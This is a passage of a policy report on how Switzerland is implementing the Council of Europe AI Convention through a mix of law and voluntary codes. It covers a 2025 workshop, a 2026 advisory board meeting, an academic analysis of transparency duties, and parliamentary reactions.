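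The auditors also traced the mix back to December 2019, when a working group of several departments advised against a general AI law. It recommended adding to sector-specific laws and supplementing them with leaflets and guidelines. The idea therefore predates the AI Convention, which gave it a new purpose. As the auditors understood the government's decision, the implementation plan should show where non-binding measures are necessary to implement the treaty, which is more demanding than listing existing measures.

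### The workshop of October 2025

About 60 people from politics, public administration, business, research and civil society attended the FOJ's working day on 27 October 2025. They included representatives of Google, Microsoft, UBS, economiesuisse, AlgorithmWatch, the trade union Syndicom and the consumer federation of French-speaking Switzerland. Members of the National Council, the larger chamber of Parliament, came from at least four parties. Expédition Futur, a politically neutral non-profit from Bern, ran the day and wrote the summary, *Comment mettre en œuvre la convention du Conseil de l'Europe sur l'IA* (Office fédéral de la justice, 2025).

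The participant list from the Federal Office of Justice (FOJ) gives each person's main theme for the morning and for the afternoon. For each of the nine themes, the FOJ presented a short text on its current thinking, and participants marked the points they found important or unclear. They then worked through the FOJ's questions in small groups. Later in the day, six mixed groups discussed topics the themes had left out.

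One theme was technical standards and codes of conduct. In its briefing text, the FOJ distinguished between two forms of soft law:

- **Self-regulation.** Private parties make their own rules. An industry adopts a code without state involvement, for example, or creates a private quality label.
- **Co-regulation.** The state takes an active part. Parliament might set a principle and leave the details to a standards body, or a public authority might approve a code that an industry has written.

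The Swiss media's code and its quality label would count as self-regulation under this definition. An industry code could move into the other category if an authority approved it.

According to the Office fédéral de la justice, most participants favoured measured regulation that builds on existing law. Some saw soft law, technical standards and regular reviews as good ways of keeping up with the technology. Some participants wanted Switzerland to stay close to international rules, especially the EU's, while others preferred a "Swiss solution" that relies more on principles and self-regulation.

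The discussions also revealed a conflict between uniform minimum standards and flexible solutions. Several groups thought that people should always know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI system. Participants regarded this as a minimum standard for both public bodies and companies, though a hospital and an online shop could tell people in different ways. A uniform standard for risk assessment is harder to set, because small companies often lack the resources for a thorough analysis. Some participants wanted the suppliers of AI systems to share the duty, but others argued that the main responsibility belongs to whoever decides how to use a system.

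Participants who argued from an economic point of view wanted supervision to stay with the state rather than pass to private actors. They may have meant only the supervision of legal duties. If they meant supervision in general, their view fits poorly with an industry setting up its own complaints office.

The FOJ warned that the summary is not meant to be representative or to show what could win a majority, and that it gives neither the FOJ's position nor the Federal Council's. Few views are attributed to named organisations, so it is unclear whether AlgorithmWatch, Syndicom and the consumer federation objected to voluntary codes or said little about them. The participants were judging ideas, since no industry had yet adopted a code under the government's plan.

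The FOJ explained its own thinking in a separate chapter. It expected the requirements for private actors to be more flexible than those for the state, and it named recommendations and guides as examples of the instruments OFCOM was preparing. The shift away from self-declarations was thus visible almost a year before OFCOM published its results.

### The Advisory Board of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 the government discussed its non-binding approach to AI with the Digital Switzerland Advisory Board, a series of meetings at which members of the government discuss digital policy with outsiders. The board considered codes of ethics, standards and voluntary commitments by individual industries, and heard the media and energy industries' views on self-regulation.

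*Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), the Swiss government's press release on the board's meeting, reports that participants from politics, business, academia and civil society "broadly welcomed" the combination of a legal framework with non-binding measures. The reported support carries limited weight because the account comes from the government itself, and Albert Rösti, whose department is in charge of the non-binding measures, chaired the meeting. Participants change from meeting to meeting, and the press release does not list the outside ones. It records no objections, but someone with serious reservations could still have "broadly" welcomed the approach.

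The best practical argument for voluntary measures, also made in the press release, is that legislation usually takes several years, so it makes sense to begin with steps that can start sooner. The media industry gave this some support by presenting its code three months after the release, while the draft law will not reach consultation until spring 2027.

But the argument holds only for industries that are ready to act. OFCOM's guide, meant to help the others, came out more than eight months after the meeting. The argument is also about using the time until the law is in force, not about whether voluntary measures should still play a part afterwards.

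### Which duties need a law

Florent Thouvenin, a law professor at the University of Zurich who had attended the workshop, examined that question in March 2026 for transparency and data protection. Thouvenin argued that Swiss constitutional law further narrows what the treaty requires of Switzerland regarding private parties, because fundamental rights bind the Swiss state but generally not private parties. The one probable exception is the right of women and men to equal pay for work of equal value. Beyond that, the treaty requires Switzerland to act on private parties only where they can affect the functioning of democracy, which mainly means the media and large communication platforms.

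At the workshop, the FOJ had described a somewhat broader scope that also included cases where fundamental rights affect private relationships indirectly, for instance through how courts interpret existing law.

Thouvenin saw no current need for legislation on the media. The Press Council's guide of January 2024 already calls for labels on AI-made content, and all the large media companies that matter for democracy have joined the council and, as far as Thouvenin could see, comply. Of all the assessments, this comes closest to judging how voluntary rules work in practice, but it rests on Thouvenin's observation, without a study of how often newsrooms follow the guide. The article appeared five weeks before the media industry presented its own code.

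Platforms were a different matter, presumably because no body like the Press Council covers them. Altogether, the article proposes five legal changes:

| Subject | Proposed legal change | Does the treaty require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | Large platforms and search engines disclose the main factors that determine what users see | Yes |
| Misleading content | Large platforms check politically or socially relevant content after a complaint and label it if it is not authentic | Probably |
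| Chatbots and other machines | People must be able to recognise that they are dealing with a machine | Only in part, as far as private parties are concerned |
| Automated decisions | Existing duties to inform people also cover decisions that are essentially automated | No |
| Training AI on personal data | The law states that the developer's interests normally prevail | No |

The last change would mainly give AI developers more legal certainty, so the list does not only call for stricter rules. The government had already proposed the first change in its October 2025 draft law on platforms and search engines.

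Thouvenin opposed a general duty to label AI-generated content, although the FOJ had earlier thought one might make sense. People and AI now produce most content together, which makes it hard to say what counts as AI-generated. According to the article, the danger comes from content that deceives people, whichever tools were used to make it. If Parliament agrees, the media code will continue to ask for more labels than the law does, which is something voluntary rules can do well.

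On this reading, a code for the energy industry might be useful to customers but would do little to help Switzerland comply with the treaty. Federal officials had concluded in 2025 that self-regulation alone would not be enough. The two positions are compatible, because the article does not address non-discrimination or supervision, and the Federal Office of Justice had found gaps in supervision, among other areas.

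### Pressure from Parliament in autumn 2026

On 2 October 2026, Schurter reported on the news site watson, in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, that National Council members from all parliamentary groups wanted stricter AI rules. They also wanted the summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027 to focus on global AI risks. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories went further and filed a motion calling for work on a binding international agreement on the severe risks of especially capable AI systems. The Federal Council rejected the motion but shared part of their concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

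The demands were about international rules for the most powerful models. They had little to do with whether a Swiss publisher or electricity supplier should write its own code, so they were hardly criticism of the voluntary measures. At most, de Ventura's motion suggests that its supporters would not trust voluntary commitments to contain the most serious risks.

Nearly 30 of the 246 members of Parliament have also formed a group on AI, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026). Its president, Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party, wants members to understand the technology before they decide how to regulate it. The software company Salesforce and the user association SwissAI support the group. It announced no position on voluntary measures when it was founded, but its members will eventually vote on the law that determines how much is left to such measures.

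OFCOM's two documents of 28 October seem to have caused little public debate. Swiss IT Magazine reported on them the same day without quoting anyone outside the government. OFCOM said it hopes the combination of binding and voluntary rules will create a more secure legal framework that also allows for AI's rapid development and potential.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious weakness of voluntary rules, including the media code, is that they carry no sanctions. The government can reply that it never meant voluntary measures to replace the law, since the planned act will cover supervision and risk assessment. Co-regulation is another possible answer. Swiss data protection law already involves the state in private certification, and Parliament could do something similar for AI codes. However, official approval is not among the four kinds of measure OFCOM listed in October.

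Coverage is also patchy, because some industries may never write a code. The Federal Council can reply that it plans general rules in areas central to fundamental rights, and Thouvenin's reading suggests that the treaty requires little of most private companies anyway. These points would not reassure everyone. An employer's AI system might, for example, reject a job applicant because of the applicant's origin. Swiss law has no general ban on discrimination between private parties, as the Office fédéral de la justice explained to the workshop, although some provisions of private law offer indirect protection. If the employer's industry has no code, the applicant depends on those provisions and on whatever the new act adds, and even a good code might not give the applicant a claim in court.

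The third problem is monitoring. Article 26 of the treaty requires states to have effective and independent mechanisms for overseeing compliance, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Switzerland has no specialised AI authority, and bodies such as the data protection commissioner and the financial market supervisor each cover only part of the field. Some workshop participants suggested a "Swissmedic for AI", modelled on the agency that supervises medicines. Another proposal was a competence centre or permanent working group to follow developments.

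The planned act may create such a supervisor, but it would enforce legal duties and would not necessarily check whether companies keep voluntary promises. OFCOM could partly fill this gap in its implementation plan by counting the existing codes, recording who has signed them and asking how many complaints the codes produce. As of early December 2026, no independent evaluation of the measures' results was known. The federal auditors came closest to one, but they finished their fieldwork more than a year before the media industry adopted its code.
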